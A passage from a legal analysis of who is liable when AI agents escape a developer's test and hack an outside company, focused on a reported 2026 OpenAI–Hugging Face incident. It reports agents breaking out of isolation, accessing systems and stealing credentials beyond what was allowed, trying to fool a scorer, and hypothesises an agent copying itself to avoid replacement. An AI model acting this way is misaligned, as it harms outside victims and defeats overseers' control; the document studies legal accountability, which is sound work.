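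Following the industry's habits is not a complete defence. In 1932 Hand ruled on two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. Their crews missed the weather warnings because the owner had not given them working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Likewise, a developer could not excuse a badly isolated test just by showing that its competitors had made the same mistake.

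### Causation and shared blame

Hugging Face would next have to show that the attack would not have happened without OpenAI's carelessness. If the carelessness was letting the test continue after the alert of 27 June, or restarting it on 7 July, this looks simple, because the agents could not have attacked if they had not been running. Hugging Face would not need to explain why the models behaved as they did.

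The claim would be harder to prove if Hugging Face argued that better training would have made the agents hold back, because nobody can look inside a model and find the reason for a decision. English courts can relax the test for causation, however. According to Whittaker, they may accept that a defendant "materially contributed" to the damage, even if the victim can't prove that it would otherwise have avoided the damage.

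OpenAI could also argue that Hugging Face was partly to blame because it should have noticed users' credentials in a public dataset on its own platform. If a jury put the loss at $5 million and found Hugging Face 20% at fault, Hugging Face would recover $4 million in California but nothing in Maryland, one of the few states that keep the old rule of contributory negligence. English courts can reduce damages for a claimant's own fault but can't refuse them altogether on that ground.

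How much a victim can recover also depends on the rules for dividing a loss between defendants, especially where a contractor built the test environment. If the contractor was 60% at fault for a $5 million loss and could not pay, joint and several liability would let the victim collect the full amount from the developer. Under proportionate liability, the victim would get only the developer's 40% share, or $2 million.

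An experiment suggests that a ban on blaming the AI could sometimes hurt victims. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four written cases about accidental harm from generative AI. The participants divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself, and 36% gave the AI some of the fault. They then learned that an AI system can't legally be at fault and had to divide the fault again.

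Some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user, instead of all going to the company, in 27% to 73% of the cases in which a participant had blamed the AI. The range depends on how the researchers counted. When participants then learned how their percentages would affect the money, they rarely moved their findings across a legal threshold. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that courts could apply joint and several liability to careless users and deployers of generative AI with little risk that jurors would adjust their findings to get around it.

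Real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together, and none of the four cases involved an agent attacking an outside company. Still, the result is worrying given AB 316, which stops a developer from blaming its AI but lets it blame the victim. In a state with contributory negligence, a victim found even slightly at fault could recover nothing.

### Limits on recovering financial loss

A careless developer may owe very little, because negligence law restricts claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't result from an injury to the claimant or damage to its property. In an English case from the 1970s, workmen cut the power cable to a steel factory. The factory's owner recovered its loss on the damaged metal in its furnace, including the profit, but not the profit on four more batches it could have melted before the power returned.

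English negligence law generally bars such claims, with exceptions, notably for professionals who take responsibility for the advice they give. Laytons' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Legal Liability* therefore goes too far in describing such claims as "not possible". But the exception for advice would not help a stranger attacked by a developer's agents, because the developer gave the stranger no advice.

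California's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2019. A huge gas leak near Los Angeles had driven residents away, and local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. The court rejected their claims because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property.

Under these rules, Hugging Face's best claim would be for the cost of repairing what the agents altered, such as a private repository. Even that claim is uncertain, because courts disagree about whether computer files count as property. The cost of replacing stolen credentials would be harder to recover, since copying a password doesn't damage it. After hackers breached the supermarket chain Schnucks, banks sued it for negligence to recover their losses, including the cost of replacing customers' cards. A federal appeals court rejected those claims in 2018, partly because contracts through the card networks already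 linked the banks to the chain. A victim with no such contract could argue that its case is different. Hugging Face could recover profits it lost while rebuilding its machines only if a court saw the loss as the result of damage to its property.

Courts restrict claims for purely financial loss because one mistake can cost an unlimited number of people money, so the restriction matters most for sudden, widespread harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines sued, claiming losses of more than $500 million, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia let it pursue a claim of gross negligence. Delta was a CrowdStrike customer whose own computers had crashed. A hotel that lost bookings because Delta's passengers never arrived would have had a much weaker claim. If an AI agent disabled a large cloud service, most of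 the victims would have weak claims like the hotel's.

### When an AI agent is a defective product

Under product liability, Hugging Face would not have to prove carelessness. American law makes commercial sellers strictly liable for injuries from products with defects in their design, manufacture or accompanying information, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025). A design is usually defective if the product is more dangerous than ordinary consumers would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm at an acceptable cost. The second test closely resembles the Hand test, so the parties would repeat much of the same argument about probability.

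American courts have often treated software as a service or as information rather than a product, though this is changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, in a case a mother brought after her son's suicide.

The July attack presents a simpler problem, because OpenAI had never supplied the research model to anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol had been on sale since 9 July, but the copies that attacked Hugging Face ran inside OpenAI with some safeguards off, so they were not the product customers received. Product liability would fit better if a hospital's scheduling agent broke into another company, because the hospital would have bought the model behind it. The victim would still face limits on recovering financial loss.

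Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 is narrower. Purely digital AI is unlikely to count as "goods" under the Act, so strict liability generally applies only when the AI is part of something physical, such as a robot. The taskforce acknowledged this gap, and the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review the Act. Extending the Act to software would not by itself help a business whose systems were breached, because the Act compensates property damage only if the property was meant for private use.

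### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) extends product liability to software. It treats AI systems as products, even when customers use them through the cloud, and treats their developers as manufacturers. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. GPT-5.6 Sol came out too early to be covered, unless OpenAI later changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

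A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people could reasonably be expected to use the product and the effect on the product of any ability to keep learning after release. An agent that broke into other people's computers while doing an ordinary task would very likely count as defective.

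The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets as far as necessary. This evidence could include the logs of what an agent did. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

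A further presumption helps the claimant when the technology is so complex that proving the case would be excessively difficult. Htin describes it as requiring the court to presume that the AI caused the harm. But the claimant must first show that a defect, or the link between the defect and the damage, is at least likely, and the manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

Manufacturers also have defences. They are not liable for a product they never placed on the market or put into service, which would probably protect a developer whose unreleased model escaped from a test. They can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. This defence would be hard to use after 2026, because Anthropic's models repeated their harmful behaviour in simulations,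 and a developer can hardly call a defect undiscoverable if it can reproduce it. Showing that a defect appeared only after release usually does not protect a manufacturer if the defect came from an update under its control.

A breached business cannot claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. Hugging Face is a company, so it could recover nothing even if OpenAI had sold the model in Europe and the defect was obvious. Some of its users could claim, but only for certain losses.

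| Loss after a break-in | Hugging Face, suing for negligence in California | An individual user, claiming under the EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring deleted or corrupted data | Possible, if the court treats the data as property | Yes, unless the user also used the data for work |
| Replacing stolen passwords | Doubtful | No, because a leak is not enough |
| Lost income | Only if it results from damage to property | Not by itself |

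The directive excludes data used for work, even if the owner also uses it privately. A freelance programmer who kept family photos and a client's files in separate folders could claim for the photos but not the files, and could not claim for a dataset used for both a hobby and a job. The drafters wanted to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits, but the rule would exclude much of the data that an agent is likely to damage on a platform like Hugging Face.

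Businesses would have gained more from a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, which dealt with fault-based claims and covered companies as well as individuals. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Courts could have ordered disclosure only for AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, so the power might not have covered a general-purpose model in a hacking test. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). It withdrew the proposal that October. A company in Europe whose systems are breached therefore has to rely on the negligence law of its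 own country, or of another country if that country's law applies.

### Whether existing law is enough

Many lawyers think existing law can handle AI. The UK taskforce saw no need for wholesale reform. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* discusses the taskforce's statement alongside the attack on Hugging Face, and predicts that judges will reject the excuse that "the AI did it" and focus on ordinary questions of duty and care. Solicitors Journal points out that judges developed modern ideas of foreseeability and reasonable care partly in response to the railways. Lior also thinks tort law, which includes negligence and product liability, is flexible enough for AI, though for now she would hold developers liable even when they are not at fault.

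An essay in Noema argues the opposite, that AI developers are liable only if they skip a well-established precaution and the victim can prove that it would have prevented the injury. On this view, a developer that does all the standard tests would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. This somewhat understates the reach of negligence law, since Hand's tugboat decision shows that a court can require a precaution that few companies take. But the essay is right about the practical difficulty, because a victim has to identify something specific that the developer should have done, and for a new kind of failure there may be no agreed answer.

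The best evidence of how American courts have treated AI comes from Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*. They searched an official database of federal court opinions for mentions of artificial intelligence in the first ten pages, and found 727 opinions by 25 April 2026. They kept the 559 cases in which AI was central to the dispute. They developed categories by reading samples of the cases, used an AI model to classify the rest, and checked some of its work by hand.

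The largest group, 217 opinions, concerned the use of AI in legal proceedings, such as to draft court filings. Another 135 were about intellectual property and 86 about consumer protection. Only 38, or about 7%, concerned negligence or other harmful conduct. In one of these, Uber's software had flagged a ride as a high risk for sexual assault, but the company neither changed the driver nor warned the passenger, who was then assaulted. That claim resembles one against OpenAI, whose staff let the test continue after the June alert.

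Yu and Hutson found that judges mostly applied existing law instead of creating new rules for AI, which supports the view that the law adapts. They also compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. About 26% of the incidents involved safety problems, failures or limitations of AI systems, but this category had no clear equivalent among the court cases. Many claims failed for procedural reasons before a judge considered the harm, for instance because the victim had agreed to arbitration or could not show a concrete injury. Near misses are unlikely to reach court because negligence law normally requires actual harm.

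The study can't show how often victims of AI accidents win compensation. It covers only federal courts, while most American negligence cases go to state courts. Cases settled before any ruling also leave no opinion to count, and the search ended before the attack on Hugging Face. Low numbers could mean that the law was failing people injured by AI, or that AI had rarely injured anyone in a way that led to a lawsuit.

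For a break-in like the one in July, the optimists are probably right about fault. A court could find OpenAI negligent under rules that are decades old, and OpenAI's own published reports would supply much of the evidence. The gap in the law is in the damages the victim could recover. A legislature could close part of it by making a careless developer pay the reasonable cost of investigating a break-in, restoring data and replacing credentials, whether or not the files count as property. The rule would exclude lost profits, so the developer would not be liable to everyone who lost business because of the attack.

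Judges would be slow to make that change, because they can act only when a suitable case reaches them. Railways caused many separate accidents over several decades, which gave courts time to improve the rules. After a single disaster, the first judgment might come years later, when uninsured victims had already gone out of business.

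## Prosecution and enforcement by public authorities

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July 2026 that his company would not take legal action against OpenAI over the July attack for the time being, but that there should be a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* Public authorities can act even if the victim does not sue. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and an attorney general or a regulator can seek fines and an order to change how a company works. Criminal charges are the hardest to prove, because most hacking offences require proof that a person meant to break in.

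### Whose intent counts under the hacking laws

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), dates from 1984. Its broadest offence covers "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, or exceeds the access they have, and so obtains information. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. Victims can also sue under the Act if the offence cost them at least $5,000 within a year.

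Most of this fits the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exploited two flaws in the software that processes its datasets, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports, and they copied private code. The requirement to act "intentionally" is harder to meet, because OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to break into programs inside a test, and there is no evidence that anyone there wanted them to access Hugging Face.

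American courts can convict a company by attributing to it the intent of employees who commit crimes at work, at least partly for the company's benefit. Law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted in The Straits Times, points out that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face. An AI agent is neither an employee nor any other kind of legal person, so it has no intent that a court could attribute to the company. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that its next step was "arguably unauthorized". If an engineer had written this, it could help convict the engineer, but coming from an agent it is evidence only of how the model tends to behave.

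Proving recklessness would not solve this problem under current law, because the CFAA's offence of recklessly damaging a computer applies only to someone who accessed the computer intentionally. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He told AFP that the company would have to be at least reckless, which he explained as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. That is stricter than the usual American definition, under which a reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If an engineer had thought on 7 July that the restarted agents had a 20% chance of attacking an outsider, she would not have been substantially certain of an attack, but a jury could still call the restart reckless under the usual definition.

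Recklessness, as usually defined, requires somebody who was aware of the risk. OpenAI had plenty of warnings, but the people leading its response in early July did not understand the agents' messages and believed they had fixed the weaknesses. Failing to notice a danger is negligence rather than recklessness. Anthropic's finding that its incidents involved "recklessness" doesn't help a prosecutor either, because it describes the model's behaviour rather than what any employee knew.

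California's hacking law covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access one. A company that launches agents might well cause access, but the law would apply only if the company did so knowingly.

### What the Perplexity ruling left open

Three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, a federal appeals court applied the CFAA to a commercial AI agent. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional agent that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity twice to keep the agent off its site, then sued. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued.

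The appeals court cancelled that order on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) reasoned that the agent was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the customer was the person using it to access Amazon. The browser ran on the customer's computer. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from it and sent back instructions, but never connected to Amazon's servers. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* treats this arrangement as central to the decision. The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It feared that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

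In this narrow ruling, Smith left open whether a company might control an agent so closely that the company itself counts as entering someone else's computer, and whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for its agent. The law firm Shumaker expects courts to face the same question under other statutes that depend on what a person knows or intends.

OpenAI's position is nearly the reverse of Perplexity's. Perplexity knew that its agent was visiting Amazon against Amazon's wishes, but a customer had sent it there. In the July attack, OpenAI set the task and ran the agents on its own machines, with no customer involved, so a court would find it harder to say that somebody else had accessed Hugging Face. But OpenAI did not know where its agents had gone. A prosecutor would also have to argue that OpenAI controlled the agents enough to be responsible for the access, even though the attack is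 best known for OpenAI's failure to control them.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A civil suit does not require proof of criminal intent. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties the state has yet to name.

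The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, but removed their safeguards for experiments. OpenAI allegedly assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

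It also describes incidents at the RubyGems code library, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. In the latest incident, on 20 September, an agent in a training run allegedly escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to an allegation reported by IBTimes UK, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. If that is true, an automatic cut-off was still missing more than two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

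Bonta said that the attack was one of 80 known incidents, the number that drew the most attention. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents may not all have been attacks on outsiders. The state says that OpenAI had made only 27 of them public when California filed the suit.

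OpenAI has published many of the central facts of the case, including the attack, the disabled safeguards and several of the missed warnings. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the cyberattack. However, OpenAI's technical report attributes the discovery to an internal alert on 19 July, which led the company's security team to the stolen credentials.

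The state's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To succeed in arguing that OpenAI misled people, the state must show that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone. Its second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI could argue that most of the break-ins each affected only one organisation. The state contends that the testing endangered internet users in general, and that this potential harm outweighs the testing's social value.

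Courts have split over using nuisance law against dangerous products. In 2019, three companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle California's case over lead paint in homes. But in 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company did not control its drugs after selling them. That reasoning would not help OpenAI much, because the agents were running on its own infrastructure.

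California is seeking civil penalties, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and an injunction. The injunction would require OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). This requirement would probably matter more than the money, because SB 53 lets a developer choose its own precautions. The injunction would bind only OpenAI, but TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was also examining Anthropic.

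OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem and had engaged constructively with the attorney general. The state's complaint, however, accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court had ruled on any of the allegations in the weeks after the filing.

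### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, could bring similar claims nationally. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, told a panel in Washington that this power could apply to companies using AI. He stressed that the case would concern the company's conduct. A developer that promised to isolate its tests and didn't might have deceived the public. To prove unfairness, the FTC would have to show that a practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh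 it. The theft of personal data would fit that test better than Hugging Face's repair costs.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of this ban. It obtains an order, and if the company breaks the order, the penalty can exceed $50,000 per violation. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for breaking a 2012 FTC order. An FTC case over the events of July would therefore mainly make it possible to fine the company after the next incident.

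### How large the fines are

SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, from large developers that break their own safety frameworks, fail to report an incident or publish false statements about catastrophic risk. An agent's attack on another company is not in itself a violation. Under the EU AI Act, refusing to withdraw a model or breaching the Act's safety and reporting duties carries a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

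The table compares the maximum penalties for a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, or about $2.3 million an hour. The federal row uses a general rule that lets a court fine a convicted company up to twice the victim's loss.

| | Highest penalty | Share of annual revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law, 80 violations by each of two defendants at $2,500 | $400,000 | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
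| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| Federal felony conviction, if the victim lost $5 million | $10 million | 0.05% | 4 hours |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |

Only the European fine is large enough to affect a company of this size. Suppose the developer promised in its SB 53 framework to pay an outsider $1 million to check its test network, then skipped the check. If the state had a one-in-ten chance of finding out, the expected fine would be at most $100,000, so breaking the promise would save at least $900,000. A developer might still keep the promise to protect its reputation or avoid a lawsuit.

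The amount in the first row could be much larger, because the Unfair Competition Law doesn't define what counts as one violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one on false advertising, counting individual misleading communications about its pelvic implants as violations. If a judge found that each OpenAI defendant had made 100,000 misleading communications, the maximum penalty would total $500 million. The state could therefore recover far more for OpenAI's statements about its tests than for its agents' actions.

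The European Commission can fine a provider only if it shows that the provider broke the Act intentionally or negligently, and the fine must be proportionate to the breach. Since the Act almost certainly did not cover OpenAI's research model, any fine would have to be for breaches involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The alternative maximum of €15 million can be a heavy burden for smaller companies, since it is 15% of turnover for a provider with turnover of €100 million.

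### The senators' proposals

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley called for making AI companies pay for the damage their agents cause. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described this position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then announced the AI Agent Accountability Act.

According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to an operator that knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to add reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to block such offences.

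Under the bill's developer standard, as MeriTalk reports it, even ordinary carelessness could be a crime, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent. OpenAI knew that its agents could hack, since it was testing how well they did it, so a trial over an attack like July's would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. That is very close to the question in a negligence case. In a newspaper article the day before the hearing, Hawley had described a more lenient standard, under which companies would be liable for designing agents "in a reckless fashion", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

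The rule for operators needs clearer wording because "recklessly" could describe either the agent or the operator. If it describes the agent, a court would have to decide whether software can be reckless. If it describes the operator, the prosecution would again have to prove that a person was aware of the risk.

The bill could also help victims. The CFAA defines loss to include the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring data, whether or not files count as property. Hugging Face would struggle to recover those costs in negligence. If the bill kept that definition and let victims use it to recover their costs, it would help them more than most fines, which go to the government.

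### The case for and against criminal liability

Murphy said that the bill would force the heads of AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time". The strongest argument for criminal liability is that executives must serve a prison sentence themselves, whereas shareholders bear a company's fines. The threat of prison also deters executives when the company is too poor to pay for the harm. In 2015 an American judge sentenced Stewart Parnell, the former head of a peanut company, to 28 years in prison over a salmonella outbreak that investigators linked to nine deaths. Parnell had known that some of his products were contaminated and shipped them anyway.

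Finding somebody that guilty is harder in the July attack. The on-call staff who advised on 27 June that the test could continue may have known more about the alert than any executive did, so a prosecutor might charge them instead of whoever set the company's priorities. Convicting the executives regardless of what they knew would punish them for their position, which American law allows in a few areas. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to correct the problem. He was fined $250, and a prison sentence on the same evidence would be much harder to defend.

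Public authorities can also sue executives under civil law. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harms it attributes to ChatGPT. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office wants to hold Altman personally liable for what it calls "reckless and willful conduct" and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure. The case concerns how customers used a product, so it won't determine who is responsible for an agent that escapes from a test.

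Criminal liability could also make companies less open. Anthropic searched its own records after the July attack and published what it found. If a company expected prosecution, its lawyers might advise that it was safer not to search. Employees could refuse to answer questions under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people, but not companies, from self-incrimination. An accident board would then lose the witnesses who could best explain why a test continued. But leniency doesn't guarantee openness. OpenAI faced no known criminal charges over its incidents, yet it had published only about a third of them, if California's figures are right.

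A narrower offence would avoid much of this drawback. Congress could make it a crime to keep running agents after learning that they have escaped, or to hide an incident from investigators. Prosecutors already bring cases over concealment. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of obstructing an FTC investigation by covering up a hack, and he received three years' probation. If it had been a crime to keep running escaped agents, OpenAI's employees could still have argued that they had repaired the known weaknesses before restarting the tests, but that defence would not have been open to anyone who knowingly left agents on the open internet.

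An offence of failing to prevent harm, like the one Australia's review suggested, would allow a company to be convicted without proof of intent. Under a similar British offence, in force since 2011, a company is guilty if someone acting on its behalf pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. An equivalent offence for AI would require the developer to prove that its isolation and monitoring were adequate, which is fair because the developer holds the logs. The US Justice Department already often declines to prosecute companies that promptly report their own crimes, cooperate and repair the harm. Extending this policy to AI incidents would give developers a reason to search their records before a victim or prosecutor did.

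## Liability without fault and punitive damages

If a court decided that OpenAI took reasonable care in July 2026, Hugging Face's negligence claim would fail. Some proposals would make the developer pay anyway. Weil argued for this in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, published within days of OpenAI's disclosure.

The Trump administration also prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but it relies on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that current liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Weil disagrees, warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human while nobody was liable under current law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

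### Abnormally dangerous activities

In the 1860s an English mill owner, John Rylands, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They failed to seal old mine shafts beneath it, and water burst through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's mine nearby. Rylands had not been careless himself, but the courts made him pay. Under the rule in Rylands v Fletcher, someone who brings onto his land a thing likely to do harm if it escapes must keep it in at his own risk.

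An agent that escapes from a test network seems to fit those words. But English courts have since narrowed the rule to exceptional dangers that harm a neighbour's interest in land, so it would not cover a stolen password.

American courts developed the idea into strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges and lawyers, summarises the law in influential books called Restatements. Under its Third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. California courts still rely on the six factors in the Second Restatement: how likely harm is, how serious it would be, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits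 the place, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Weil thinks frontier AI development belongs in this category, which he says exists for substantial risks that remain after reasonable precautions. OpenAI had forbidden its models to do this kind of thing, trained them to obey, and isolated the test, but they still got out.

That argument weakened in August, when OpenAI disclosed that it had missed several warnings before the attack. If stopping the tests would have prevented the attack, reasonable care could have removed the risk, and a court might tell Hugging Face to sue for negligence instead. A federal appeals court reasoned this way in 1990, after a railway car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago. It refused to hold the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable because careful handling of the car would have prevented the leak. Hugging Face could plead both claims,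 but its evidence that OpenAI was careless would weaken its case for strict liability.

The outcome also depends on how broadly a court describes the activity. Running AI agents may soon be as ordinary as driving, since so many businesses now use them, but very few companies run thousands of agents that have some safeguards turned off and are trying to hack software.

The kind of loss is a bigger obstacle, because the Third Restatement limits the doctrine to physical harm, meaning injury to people or damage to land or tangible property. Hugging Face's losses were credentials, copied data and staff time, so it might win without proving carelessness and still recover almost nothing. The doctrine would suit a case in which an agent shut down a hospital's power and injured patients.

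### The wild-animal analogy

A zoo that keeps a tiger is liable if the tiger escapes and mauls someone, even if the cage was sound. Weil would hold AI developers to a similar rule, which requires no new theory of what an AI system is. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that AI systems are legally objects, not persons, in every jurisdiction that has ruled on the question. Animals are also legally objects, and a court can make an owner pay for harm an animal causes without deciding what the animal intended.

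American law has traditionally been more lenient with keepers of dogs than with keepers of tigers, though many states have changed the rule for bites. Dog keepers are strictly liable only if they know or have reason to know that their particular dog is unusually dangerous. Under the dog rule, Anthropic would probably not have been strictly liable for the earliest known break-in, in January. OpenAI probably would have been liable by July, because its agents had already escaped. The tiger rule also covers the first attack, so it suits sudden harms much better.

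AI models vary more in how dangerous they are than tigers do, however. In Anthropic's simulations, newer models took severely harmful actions much less often than Claude Mythos 5. A model that is harmless when it drafts an email can also be dangerous when it has a command line and an open internet connection. A statute could deal with this by applying strict liability only to agents that can break into computers unaided.

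The animal rule also covers only the dangers characteristic of wild animals, so a visitor who trips over a sleeping tiger has to prove negligence. By analogy, a developer would not be strictly liable if its agent gave a customer the wrong delivery date. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) likewise recommends strict liability for only some AI harms. It distinguishes failures of capability, which should become rarer as models improve, from failures of alignment, in which a capable system pursues goals that conflict with its user's. Alignment failures may become more dangerous as models improve, so they are better candidates for the animal rule. For Hugging Face, though, the rule has the same weakness as the doctrine on dangerous activities, because it too covers only physical harm.

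### Treating the agent as an employee

Under vicarious liability, employers have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, however carefully they hired and trained them. Weil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the doctrine could plausibly extend to AI agents. In his July article, Weil is more pessimistic about current law, because an AI agent is not an employee and has no legal duty that it could breach.

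If the law did treat agents as employees, OpenAI would probably have had to pay for the July attack. Weil argues that the agents used unlawful means to pursue the goal OpenAI had set them, which was a top score. It would not matter much that OpenAI had forbidden those means. In 1862 an English court held a bus company liable when one of its drivers cut across a rival bus and overturned it, although the company had told its drivers never to obstruct other buses.

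METR later found that the agents were trying to fool the scorer, which worked against OpenAI's goal of accurately measuring what its models could do. A court would probably still see the agents as doing their job, just as it would a salesman who lies to customers to meet his target.

Employers usually don't pay when an employee acts for purely private reasons. In Weil's example, a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who breaks a customer's arm by working the door too roughly, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. The UK Supreme Court applied this distinction in 2020, when it held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an auditor who had published the payroll records of almost 100,000 colleagues because of a grudge against the company.

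This creates a gap for AI, because a model may acquire a goal in training that its developer never intended. For example, a hospital's scheduling agent might break into a cloud company to copy itself so that the hospital can't replace it. The agent would resemble the auditor with a grudge, and Weil thinks the employee rule probably wouldn't cover its conduct. Companies would then be liable for harm an agent caused by pursuing its assigned work too aggressively, but not for harm it caused after abandoning that work.

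Some American courts would leave a smaller gap. In 1968 a federal appeals court made the US government pay after a drunken Coast Guard sailor opened the valves of a dry dock and flooded it. The sailor was not trying to serve the Coast Guard, but the court thought misbehaviour by sailors returning to their ship was a foreseeable part of running one. A court could similarly treat unintended goals as an ordinary risk of training AI models.

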